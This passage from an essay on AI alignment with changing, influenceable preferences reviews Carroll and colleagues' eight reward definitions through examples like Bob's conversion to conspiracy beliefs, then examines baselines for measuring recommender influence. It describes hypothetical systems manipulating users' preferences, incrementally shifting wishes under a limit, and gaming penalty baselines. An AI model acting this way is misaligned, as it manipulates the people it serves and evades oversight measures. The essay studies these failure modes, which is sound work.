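Each of these methods requires choosing which version of a person should judge the system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight answers. In the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, a system collects a reward for each action. The paper adds to this model a cognitive state θ for the person, which can include her preferences, beliefs and moods, and which the system's actions can change. Each state has its own reward function, R_θ, which can be used to evaluate any action, including actions the system takes while she is in a different state.

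In the paper's main example, Bob is either a sceptic or a believer in conspiracy theories. At each step, such as a day, a system either shows him conspiracy content, after which he is a believer, or does nothing, after which he is a sceptic. As a sceptic, Bob rates doing nothing at 10 points and the content at −100. As a believer, he rates doing nothing at −100 and the content at 100.

Suppose Bob starts as a sceptic and the system runs for three days. If it does nothing, he gives it 10 points a day, or 30 in total. If it shows him the content every day, he gives it −100 on the first day and 100 on each of the next two, because by then he is a believer, which makes 100 in total. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's daily ratings will therefore convert him. Over two days it wouldn't, because showing him the content would total 0 and doing nothing would total 20.

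If Bob's final self judges all three days, converting him scores 300 and leaving him alone scores 30. Conversion would still score higher if the system ran for only one day. If his initial self judges all three days, conversion scores −300 and the system leaves him alone. But if he was already a believer when the system started, his initial self wants the content, and the system will keep him a believer indefinitely.

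The next table applies all eight definitions to the three-day example.

| Definition | Who judges | Bob starts as a sceptic | Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is each day | Converts him | Keeps him a believer |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Converts him | Keeps him a believer |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Leaves him alone | Keeps him a believer |
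| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been each day without the system | Leaves him alone | Shows the content once, then stops |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is each day, but the system may not alter how he develops | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Keeps him a believer |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Bob the designer considers right | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer |
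| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

ParetoUD permits a course of action only if every version of the person finds it at least as good as inaction. Of the permitted courses, it selects one that cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Only ParetoUD and the constrained definition leave Bob alone in both cases.

The same caution looks worse in another of the paper's examples. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged when she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired. The numbers are the same as in Bob's example, with "tired" in place of "sceptic" and "energetic" in place of "believer". Under the two cautious definitions, the trainer therefore never nudges her, while under the definitions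 that lead to Bob's conversion, it gets her exercising. A formula based only on these numbers can't protect Bob and also help Diana. Carroll and colleagues don't insist that nudging her is right, since it might be paternalistic, but most people would probably want to treat the two cases differently.

The paper illustrates a further problem with some of the other definitions, using an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system judged by his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is miserable every day. A system judged by the natural shifts definition does the same, because he would have kept his ambition without the system. So does a system judged by the myopic definition, which also favours clickbait in cases where a system that looked further ahead would account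 for the resulting loss of trust.

The privileged definition works if the designer picks the right version of the person, but how to pick that version is the problem the definition was meant to solve. Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition as a definition of this kind.

They also match the definitions roughly to current practice. Training recommenders by reinforcement learning on clicks resembles the real-time definition, and training chatbots on people's ratings of finished replies resembles the final one. These are the two definitions under which the system converts Bob when he starts as a sceptic.

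The examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each definition can fail but not how often it would. The definitions fail even though the examples assume the system knows exactly how Bob's preferences work, so better data about people wouldn't settle which version of them should judge. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or make difficult moral decisions about which influence is acceptable. They remain fairly hopeful, because people often manage to help friends whose wishes are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

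### Too far from what?

Most of these methods compare a person with some baseline, and a bad baseline can undo their protection.

Initial preferences are the easiest baseline to record, but another system may already have shaped them, as in the case where Bob starts as a believer. They are also noisy. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people often departed from their own usual answers, so a system that holds Ana to a single early measurement is partly preserving random variation in her answers. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also notes, in its work on avoiding side effects, that comparing outcomes with the starting point can penalise a system for changes it didn't cause.

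Random recommendations sound more neutral, but they influence people too. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* cites evidence that people tend to follow recommendations closely even when these are random. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) offers a simple way to estimate the effect. In its model, opinions run from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). A user who always clicks ends up with the opinion

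ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀

where x₀ is her original opinion, u₀ is the position of the articles she sees, and η is the weight of her original opinion. If she starts at −1 and η is 0.7, a feed entirely in favour moves her to −0.4. A random feed that averages 0 moves her to −0.7. Measured against the random feed, the one-sided feed seems to have moved her by only 0.3, half of the true 0.6. In the simulations from 2022, random recommendations also made users' tastes drift, in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders.

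Taking the system away from some people in an experiment can provide a better baseline. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US elections in which people lost access to Facebook. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. A company could estimate its influence on preferences in the same way, by pausing the service for a random selection of willing users and later asking everyone the same neutral questions. As with sealed forecasts, friends who still used the service could influence those without it.

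Comparing a system with "doing nothing" is hard because a feed has to contain something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count serving ordinary news as doing nothing and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. A company that could choose its own default might pick one very similar to its product, which would make the product's measured influence close to zero.

The starting point of the comparison also matters. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* compares each action with doing nothing for that step only. This avoids penalising an agent repeatedly for one action, and suits a robot that might knock over a vase. It has a serious flaw for preferences, because each small change becomes part of the next starting point. An assistant allowed to move Ana's wish by up to two points a week could take it from 40 to 80 in 20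 weeks without breaking the limit.

Comparing Ana's preferences with those she would have had without the assistant would catch that, but it can also block good changes. Suppose the assistant truthfully tells her that people with similar doubts often found a trial month helpful. She goes and loves the city for reasons she discovered herself. The assistant is then penalized for as long as she wants to live there, and it could reduce the penalty by talking her out of moving.

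Kanwal and Tran try to allow good changes to preferences. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations, and they don't think neutrality is possible. They propose that a system try to improve a person's well-being within limits set by her *meta-preferences*, which are her preferences about how a system may change her. One limit is on conflict between her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values, and another is on how much she would regret the whole course of events by the end. Carroll and colleagues had listed the inability to state meta-preferences directly as a limitation of their own model.

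These limits could allow the trainer to help Diana, but a manipulative system could also satisfy them. The test for regret relies on the person's judgment after the change, so converting Bob would pass. An assistant could reduce Ana's inner conflict by wearing down her attachment to her family until she had no reservations about the job. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far a system may shift people's preferences and beliefs, which would catch some of these cases but would again require a baseline. They present the mathematics as a sketch and report no experiments.

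*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants commonly target a user's currently inferred preferences, and so fail to account for changes in the user or in society.

A company could still use an imperfect baseline as an alarm instead of a penalty. If randomly paused users and active users came to want very different things, the company could investigate whether the active users knew about the influence and could easily have switched it off. The assistant would have no reason to talk Ana out of a city she loves, as long as the company never used the alarm to train the assistant or to choose between versions of it.
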